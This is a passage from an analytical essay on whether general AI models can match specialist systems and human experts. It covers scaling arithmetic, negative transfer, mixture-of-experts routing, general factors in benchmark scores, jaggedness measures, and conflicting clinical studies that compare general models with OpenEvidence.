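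The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. If one specialist takes one unit of compute to train, ten specialists take ten units. A single general model with ten times the parameters, trained on all ten fields' text, takes 100 units if every piece of text passes through every parameter. On these assumptions, training the ten specialists takes a tenth of the compute.

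However, the assumption of equal resources favors specialists. A general model can serve customers in every field, so its developers can justify spending more on it than a company could on a product for one field. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to eliminate models that are too expensive or inaccurate, but it could eliminate a specialist just as easily if few customers share the cost of building it.

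### Shared structure and negative transfer

The calculation above assumes that the ten fields have nothing in common, but medicine, law and engineering all require a command of language, and many fields use the same mathematics. A general model could store this shared material once.

Suppose a share s of a specialist's parameters holds material that all ten fields need. A general model that gives every field the equivalent of m parameters then needs sm for the common part and 10(1 − s)m for the ten separate parts. If its total size is N, m equals N/(10 − 9s). With the same exponent of 0.3, the results are:

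| Share of material common to all fields | Effective parameters per field | Reducible loss compared with a specialist of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10N | 2.0 times |
| Half | 0.18N | 1.7 times |
| Nine tenths | 0.53N | 1.2 times |
| All | N | Equal |

The penalty falls slowly at first as the fields share more material. Even when half of each field's material is common to all ten, the ten separate halves still take up most of the model. The penalty would stay sizable for a field with a lot of material of its own, such as thousands of facts about rare diseases.

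Besides saving space, sharing can give a field more usable data. Longpre and colleagues replace D in the formula with an effective amount of data, in which text in other languages counts for less or, if it interferes, as a negative amount. Applied to technical fields, the same idea shows how a general model could beat a specialist. Suppose a field has one unit of its own text, and nine other fields have nine units in total, each worth a tenth as much to the first field. The general model then has the equivalent of 1.9 units. If β is also 0.3, the part of its loss that depends on data is about 18 percent lower than the specialist's. A specialist with little text cannot make up for this just by training on it repeatedly, since Longpre and colleagues find that repeating the same text many times brings diminishing returns.

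Their 774 training experiments illustrate how sharing works in practice. In one set, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of text in two languages and measured how much text each model needed to match the loss that a model trained on one language had reached after 42 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A model that needs exactly twice as much text has neither gained nor lost from the second language. They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others.

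Closely related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another. On average, though, the second language interfered. On a scale where zero is neutral, the mean score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on more languages, the loss in each language rose, but it rose less in larger models, as the capacity argument predicts. Joint training reduced computing efficiency most for English, which suggests that English gains less from other languages than they gain from it. If technical fields behave similarly, those with the most data of their own could lose the most from sharing a model. That similarity is quite uncertain, because languages differ from one another in other ways than oncology differs from chip design.

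Interference between languages is a form of negative transfer, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer to competition between tasks for capacity and to conflicting gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust each parameter in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. For example, a model might have one parameter, w, with a loss of (w − 1)² in one field and (w + 1)² in another. Training on the first field moves w toward 1, and training on the second moves it toward −1. Training on both equally leaves w at 0, with a loss of 1 in each field, while two specialist models, each trained on one field, would each reach a loss of 0.

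A second parameter, v, can remove the conflict if the model uses it only for inputs from the second field. If w = 1 and v = −2, the model uses w = 1 for the first field and w + v = −1 for the second, and the loss is 0 in both. But the model has to recognize which field an input belongs to. *DBES* gives the example of "9.11", which can be a decimal or a software version number. As a decimal, 9.11 is smaller than 9.9, but version 9.11 usually comes after version 9.9. Training on arithmetic and on software records pulls a model toward opposite answers unless it takes the context into account. More capacity helps with both causes of negative transfer, but it helps with conflicting gradients only if the model learns to tell the cases apart.

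### A theorem that favors generalists

Dalla Riva (2026), however, proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that if a general model has no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks, it matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. Excess loss is the difference between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss.

Dalla Riva treats a model as a way of sorting states of the world into groups. The model can't distinguish states in the same group, so it has excess loss if they call for different predictions. For example, patients might come in four equally common kinds, depending on whether their infection is bacterial or viral and whether their kidneys are healthy or damaged. One task is to predict whether an antibiotic will work, which depends on the infection. Another is to predict whether a certain painkiller is safe,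 which depends on the kidneys. A specialist in either task needs only two groups. A general model that distinguishes all four kinds of patient has no excess loss on either task, so it matches each specialist on its own task and beats it on the other.

In outline, the proof is that excess loss can never be negative, and the general model's excess loss on the mixture is the average of its excess losses on all the tasks. If that average is zero, its excess loss on every task must be zero.

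The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of zero excess loss. Suppose the general model has room for only two groups. If it sorts patients by infection, it has to guess about the kidneys, which adds one bit of excess loss on the painkiller task and half a bit on average. Dalla Riva shows that every available model has positive excess loss when none can make all the distinctions the tasks require. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the generalist matches the specialists. The two arguments are compatible because Goldfeder and colleagues assume that capacity is scarce, while the theorem applies when capacity is sufficient.

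Real models have some excess loss, and the average can be small even when the excess in one field is large. If ten equally weighted fields have an average excess of 0.01, one field could have an excess of 0.1 and the others none. A technical specialty might make up only one ten-thousandth of a model's training text. Its excess could then be up to 10,000 times the average, so a model could be nearly perfect overall and still lack expertise in that specialty.

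Another of Dalla Riva's results suggests that a general model is most likely to fall short in rare specialties. It concerns a model that trades accuracy against simplicity, with a penalty β for each bit of extra detail in its sorting. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in the loss formula.) Such a model should keep two equally common groups apart only if the distinction improves its predictions by more than β bits on average. A distinction that matters in one of every 10,000 contexts can improve them by at most 0.0001 bits, so the general model would merge the groups at any penalty above that. A specialist might need the same distinction in one of every ten contexts and would keep it at penalties up to 0.1, a thousand times higher. Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training follows this rule exactly.

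A modest amount of specialist data may be enough for a model to preserve a distinction. Dalla Riva trained tiny language models on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets, and varied the fraction of the code that still had its brackets. The models then had to tell properly bracketed code from code with shuffled brackets. They scored close to zero when trained with no bracketed code, 0.46 with 10 percent, and 0.78 with 100 percent. A tenth of the bracketed code therefore gave more than half the benefit, though the models were far too small to represent commercial systems.

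The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has stored. Dalla Riva calls any shortfall a "decoding gap". A model may have the knowledge to solve a problem but fail to combine it within the computing steps available. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning can reduce the gap. Dalla Riva leaves open how large the gap is in practice.

Finally, the theorem compares models by how well they predict text. A perfect predictor of chess commentary would reproduce the moves human players tend to write, including their mistakes. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was not trained to predict human moves and could play better ones. A model that matches every specialist at predicting text may therefore still fall short of a specialist system at its task.

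### Mixture of experts

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which puts specialization inside a general model. Some layers of the network contain many subnetworks, known as experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, selects 8 of 256 experts for each token.

The design addresses both the extra compute that breadth requires and conflicting gradients. In the earlier example, training a general model with ten times a specialist's parameters took 100 units of compute because all the text passed through all the parameters. If a router sends each token through only a tenth of them, training takes about ten units, the same as training ten specialists. When the router sends arithmetic and software versions to different experts, training on one no longer has to change the parameters that handle the other.

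Developers usually do not assign subjects to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The experts and the router learn together, and how they divide the work varies. *DBES* measured how differently several models route text from different fields, with 0 meaning identical routing and 1 meaning no overlap. A large Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored 0.58 for medical questions and 0.56 for legal ones, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 and 0.39. The Qwen model has fairly distinct groups of experts for medicine and law, while DeepSeek-R1 relies more on the same experts across fields. *DBES* treats such specialization as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, so these scores do not show which model is better at medicine.

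Goldfeder and colleagues cite mixture of experts as evidence for specialization, arguing that even supposedly general models do best by specializing internally. Dalla Riva instead treats the whole system as one function, because the router and all the experts are fixed after training and the router sees only the input, with no label that identifies the task. The theorem about generalists therefore applies to it as it does to any other model. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task would be different, because the parameters would change from task to task.

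Dalla Riva's classification is more useful for judging whether a general model can match specialists. A mixture-of-experts model is still a single general model, however its parts divide the work. It resembles the "big switch" that Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed in 1971, except that it learns both the specialists and the switch.

The exception that Goldfeder and colleagues allow for internal specialization also makes their prediction hard to test. If a general model equaled the best protein specialist, they could say that it had specialized internally, and in some sense they would be right. But for a laboratory choosing between the two, the general model would still predict protein structures as well as the specialist does. The theoretical case for specialists is then mainly about efficiency. In the extreme case, developers could join ten specialists with a reliable router and get a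 system that matches all ten, but it would have to store all their parameters. Anything the fields have in common would reduce the number of parameters needed.

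## Whether skills go together, in people and in AI models

In theory, whether broad capability brings expert skill depends on how much different fields have in common, which is hard to measure directly. Researchers can study this indirectly by testing many people, or many AI models, on many tasks and checking whether those who do well at one also do well at the others. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century, and researchers now test AI models this way too. Skills go together in both people and AI models, but people still need years of practice to become experts, and some of the reasons for that do not apply to AI.

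### Why a bright person is not automatically an expert

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, was responsible. Later research, summarized in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), found that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, and that g predicts educational attainment and job performance in many occupations.

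Expert skill is much more specific. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. For positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players placed only about three correctly. So the master's advantage came from years of play, which had taught the master to recognize common groups of pieces and remember each group as one item, rather than from a better memory in general.

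The finding came from a very small sample of three people, and Fernand Gobet and Simon later corrected it in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996). Strong players recall random positions somewhat better than weaker players do, but their advantage is much smaller than on positions from real games.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practiced repeating random digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits the student could repeat rose from 7 to about 80, partly because the student learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, the student could repeat only about 6.

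General ability does help a little. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), by Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, pooled studies of chess players and found a correlation of 0.24 between reasoning ability and chess skill. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.24, the two share about 6 percent of their variation (0.24 squared). The correlation was 0.32 among players without an official rating and 0.14 among rated ones. Reasoning ability may matter most while people are learning the game. Weak reasoners may also give up before they earn a rating, which would make rated players more alike in reasoning ability and lower the correlation.

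Practice in one field also does little to improve skill in distant ones. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed experiments that tested whether chess lessons, music lessons or short-term memory exercises improved schoolwork or general reasoning. The gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, and close to zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging.

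These results are compatible with g. Intelligence tests mostly use tasks that people have not practiced, whereas expertise depends on a large stock of patterns and facts from one field. Even talented people take a long time to build that stock. In a 2007 survey of Argentine chess players, Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average. The fastest took about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000.

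### Which human limits apply to a model

The most obvious reason one person can't master fifty fields is lack of time, which hardly applies to AI. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 5,000 times as much. Developers can also add legal text to a model's training without removing any medical text, whereas a doctor who takes up law has less time for medicine.

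The limits on human memory apply only in part to AI models. People can attend to only a few items at once, which is why the chess master needs to remember pieces in groups. A model can take in hundreds of pages at once. But its long-term storage is finite, and a rare specialty may contribute too little to its training for the model to learn fine distinctions, as Dalla Riva's analysis suggests.

Limited exposure is a more serious problem. A model can learn from case reports from thousands of hospitals, while an oncologist mainly sees patients at one. But specialists also learn things they never write down. Surgeons seldom describe how diseased tissue feels, and researchers rarely publish experiments they abandoned after a week, so even a model trained on nearly all written text gets very little information about either.

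Reading is also different from practice. Chess players soon find out whether their plans worked. Developers can give models this kind of practice on tasks that a computer can score, which has made models better at some things than others. Such practice is much harder to provide for decisions whose results take years to appear. A model may also be unable to learn on the job. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it would not gain experience from a month's work as a new employee would, unless it could keep notes.

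Human specialization is therefore weak evidence that AI models must specialize too. It gives more reason to expect them to have weaknesses in fields where the important knowledge isn't written down or useful feedback comes slowly.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models. To see how far benchmark scores rise and fall together, researchers use factor analysis or a closely related method, principal component analysis. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. If this component captures most of the variation and every benchmark has a positive weight, researchers describe it as a general factor.

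In the simplest case, there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component then accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With five unrelated benchmarks this is 20 percent, because a component can always capture one benchmark's worth. It is 60 percent when r is 0.5, and 92 percent when r is 0.9.

Studies of AI models all find a large first component, but its size varies:

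| Study | Data | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence tests, as Krakauer summarizes them | Many sets of tests | 40 to 60 percent |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90 percent |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |

The last row comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. The paper's benchmarks are more varied than Krakauer's five, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

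A large general factor can also appear simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose ten models from 2021 average 20 percent on each of two benchmarks, and ten from 2025 average 80 percent. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and scores on one are unrelated to scores on the other. Across all twenty models, the two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.9.

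The median correlation between how any two of Epoch AI's benchmarks rank models is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that skill carries over between fields almost as well as within them, but Epoch AI warns that some of these benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of late 2025, which almost any test would rank in a similar order.

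Comparing models from the same period can reduce the problem. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It accounted for 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onward, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Models may be becoming more specialized, but, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish this.

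### What the general factor leaves out

After removing the first component, Epoch AI found a second that was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern of skills matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on programming.

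The pattern has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' scores in individual fields with their general scores. Claude models still did better in software than their general scores would predict, but the math scores of two recent models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were within a point of their general scores.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". If it is deep, models have one underlying ability, and improving that ability makes them better at everything. If it is contingent, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. A model would then be an expert only in fields its developer had trained it in.

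Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also fits that explanation, though such training might still help with other fields. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared them for. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders do not know what is in the training data.

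Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. Here too, AI improved across many tasks, mostly continuously and with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. That makes it less likely that a general model will stay at a beginner's level in one kind of written work while it masters the rest. The result fits both explanations, because training for every industry would produce the same pattern.

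### How many weak fields to expect

Even a strong general factor leaves room for many weaknesses. Suppose that general ability and skill in a given field correlate at 0.8 across models, and that both follow a bell curve. A model is 2 standard deviations above the average model in general ability. Its expected skill in the field is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. Actual skill varies around that value with a standard deviation of

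√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

A skill level of 1 is one of these smaller standard deviations below 1.6, so the model has a 16 percent chance of falling below 1 in any given field. Over 50 fields, it would fall below 1 in about 8.

The result is sensitive to the correlation. Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks have correlations of 0.46 to 0.96 with its general index, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat inflated because the index includes those benchmarks.

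| Correlation with general ability | Expected skill in the field | Chance of falling below 1 | Fields below 1, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 3 percent | About 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 16 percent | About 8 |
| 0.46 | 0.92 | 54 percent | About 27 |

If the deviations in different fields are independent, then at a correlation of 0.8 the chance that a model has no field below 1 is less than one in 5,000. If they are not independent, the average number of weak fields is still 8, but the weak fields come in clusters. A model that is poor at interpreting images might be below 1 in radiology, architecture and animation together. In the extreme case where all 50 deviations are identical, there is an 84 percent chance that the model has no weak fields and a 16 percent chance that all 50 are weak.

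If the standard stayed the same, a model with more general ability would fall below it less often. A model 4 standard deviations above the same average would have an expected skill of 3.2 and almost no chance of falling below 1. Its weaknesses would be as large as before relative to its own average, but that average would be much higher.

All these calculations compare AI models only with each other. A model with a skill of 1 is well above the average model, but it could be far above human specialists in one field and far below them in another. Suppose three models solve 60, 75 and 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and produce acceptable work on 2, 3 and 4 percent of a set of animation projects. The correlation between the two skills is a perfect 1, yet the best model fails at 96 percent of the animation projects. A correlation across models shows whether the models that are better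 at one thing are also better at another. It doesn't show which abilities a particular model lacks, including those that all models lack.

### A general score without a true unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. Epoch AI builds it by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

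expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The method can compare models that took different tests if the tests overlap enough. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The index also has versions for single fields. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall performs as well in mathematics as expected of a model with 160 overall. Epoch AI puts every field on the same scale as the general index, so equal scores in mathematics and software do not mean that a model is equally close to human experts in both. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialized model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field.

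More fundamentally, critics object that AI capability has no true measuring scale. Epoch AI treats a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on its index, but the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them.

Other measures space the models differently. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Three models spaced 10 points apart, or about two doublings, might then have time horizons of half an hour, 2 hours and 8 hours. The two steps are equal on the index, but in hours the second is four times as large as the first,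 and nothing in the data shows which spacing is right.

The objection is sound. Whether a model is further behind in law than it is ahead in physics depends on how one scale is converted to the other, and no conversion is neutral. We can still rank performance within a field, for example by reporting that one model outperforms another at law, or that most practicing lawyers outperform both.

### Measuring jaggedness against people

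In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind put different tasks on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each one. They cap these scores so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the scores. It is zero for a model that has the same score on every task, whether that score is above or below the human average.

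The worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On the puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below average, and its jaggedness index was 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both tasks, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and its index fell to 0.91.

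The unit still depends on whose scores are used. The contest admits only students who did well in an earlier round, while the puzzle scores come from a broader group. If the contest scores had come from the general public, the first model's lead in mathematics and its jaggedness would both have been much larger. Two tasks are also too few to show much about a model's profile, and the example is meant only to illustrate the method.

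### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined where AI models are weak. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one of several AI models had gotten wrong. The final 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question.

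On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The stricter measure requires a model to be right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four variants. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8 percent. If its tries were independent, it would get sixteen out of sixteen right only about 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because its errors are concentrated on certain questions. But models rarely failed a whole family of four question variants. In most families where one of the top 12 models made any error, it got three of the four variants right on every try. A model that could not count objects would fail all four, so these errors look more like lapses than missing skills.

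People working alone with pen and paper answered 91 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that two or more of the four testers missed. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row. There is good evidence that models are unreliable at easy tasks, but not that they are less reliable than people.

Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the types that people found easier. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency score rose by 42 points on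 mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Choosing questions that models had failed exaggerates the models' weaknesses, but it does not explain why those weaknesses are so different from human ones.

### Paid work across many trades

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures skill on work that clients pay professionals to do. The researchers bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in 23 categories that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken its maker 11.5 hours. An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

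In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Agents did relatively well at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. On other work they handed in corrupted files, drawings made of basic shapes, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues note that many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially when they needed to look at it or try it out.

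The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

With a score of 41.3 percent, the leading model still falls short of the hired professional on most projects. But it matches professionals on about two projects in five across 23 kinds of work, which probably no single freelancer could do.

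Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking with the client or working in a team. In those respects, the index probably understates the advantage of human specialists.

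The two benchmarks rank the leading models differently. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on the easy questions, by 83 percent to 74 percent on the strict measure, but Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the freelance projects. A single general score for each model could not account for both results. Such reversals are most likely among models close in overall ability, because the general factor explains little of the difference between them.

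### Lapses of taste and judgment

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who used Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks its remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and concludes that the model "almost" meets this definition. It turned a small keyboard into a game console on the first attempt, without public instructions. Its plan for a new business would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it.

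Mollick also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course website with tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model found none of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once it was pointed out.

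Mollick says the weaknesses are no longer about simple errors, while Kelly and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 still makes them on about 7 percent of single tries. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of the errors on the easy questions involve pictures, and Mollick's projects mainly required code, research and writing. His evidence is his own experience with tasks he chose, and he admits he cannot always tell a lapse of taste from an unclear request.

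If he is right, the general factor is weak evidence about the kind of skill the model lacks. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component are mainly tests of science, programming, mathematics and puzzles, where an answer or a program is either right or wrong. Fable 5.2 could get a perfect score on all of them and still not notice that a course is dull, or that a research project is not worth two years of work.

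## General models compared with specialist systems and human experts

To find out whether a strong general model outperforms a system built for one field, researchers have to give both the same tasks, because scores that rise together across models do not show this. General models have done better in many of these comparisons in fields that work with text and formal symbols, though the results in medicine conflict. Specialist systems still do better in several fields that work with other kinds of data.

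### BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters and training text that was about half financial. On a test of multi-step questions about company reports, it answered 43 percent correctly. GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released the same month, answered 76 percent correctly, but it was worse at identifying the names of people and companies in financial documents. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took nearly a hundred times as much computing power to train, so its higher score does not show that the financial text was useless.

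In medicine, Google made Med-PaLM by tuning a general model with 540 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4 then reached 90.2 percent on the same test with no extra medical training. GPT-4 was prompted using Medprompt, a method that shows the model similar questions with worked answers, has it reason step by step, and takes a vote over several attempts.

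GPT-4 did not outperform existing systems on every task. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) tested how well models find disease names in medical text. GPT-4 scored 71.3 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed names and false alarms, while the best existing system scored 90.0.

### Clinical tools in 2026

Many physicians now use OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. In June 2026 Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models beat it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they compared three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI.

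The study had three stages, which The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes. The systems answered 500 exam questions from MedQA, then 500 tasks that measured their agreement with physicians' judgment, and finally 100 real questions from clinicians at work. The second set came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria that physicians wrote. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores for the first two stages:

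| System | Exam questions | Health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 percent | 79.3 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 percent | 88.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6 percent | 77.0 percent |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 percent | 62.6 percent |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 percent | 61.3 percent |

On the exam questions, Gemini got 487 right and OpenEvidence 448, a difference much too large to be luck. But it could reflect leakage, where a model has seen the test's answers during training. The study's peer reviewers raised this problem because both question sets are public. If Gemini were no better than OpenEvidence but had memorized a random share m of the answers, while OpenEvidence had memorized none, Gemini's score would be m + (1 − m) × 0.896. That equals its actual score of 0.974 only if m is 0.75, so leakage would have to cover three quarters of the questions to explain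 the whole gap. This is possible for a widely copied test, but less leakage would explain only part of the gap.

The 100 clinicians' questions are better evidence, because Vishwanath and colleagues added them in response to the reviewers. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models won again. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, found this stage among the most compelling but thought that overall ratings favored the general models' more fluent style. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged that it had refused the researchers access to its software, which they had wanted for a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

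Another study soon reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They then had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. Each system's "win difference" was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence had a win difference of 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 for the quality of its sources. None of the general models had a clearly positive win difference on any of the five measures.

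OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for it. The questions came from its users, who may ask it mostly the kinds of question it handles well. Only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. Some checks reduce these concerns. Physicians who had never had an OpenEvidence account still preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23 points. So did physicians who judged answers to 187 HealthBench questions, by 14 points.

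The HealthBench results are the most informative because both studies used questions from that benchmark and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini easily beat OpenEvidence in the first study, where a panel of AI models scored the answers, but lost in the second, where physicians compared answers side by side. The use of AI judges does not fully explain the difference, since AI judges in the second study also tended to rank OpenEvidence first on physicians' own questions. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests, or scoring answers against fixed criteria may favor different qualities than comparing them directly.

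A third test shows how much the ranking depends on the task. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten systems 1,536 items in Chinese. On 319 questions about medical guidelines, every system got between 311 and 318 right. The systems differed far more on open-ended cases, where graders checked each answer against a list of specific points. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, came first overall with 0.563 out of 1. OpenEvidence scored 0.449, and Kimi K3, a general model, scored 0.446. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on cases that stated the clinical question, but first on laboratory reports where the system had to notice the problem itself.

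Baichuan-M4 was the best of the ten at citing the right evidence for those laboratory reports, but the worst at recommending what to do. A single medical score may not show this difference. Zhao and colleagues also warn that two medical systems are too few to draw conclusions about medical AI as a class.

These studies don't establish that either kind of system is better at medicine. The two now differ little in exam knowledge, and the remaining differences depend heavily on who asks the questions and how graders score the answers. None of the three studies measured whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a tricky case.

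### Interpreting laboratory experiments

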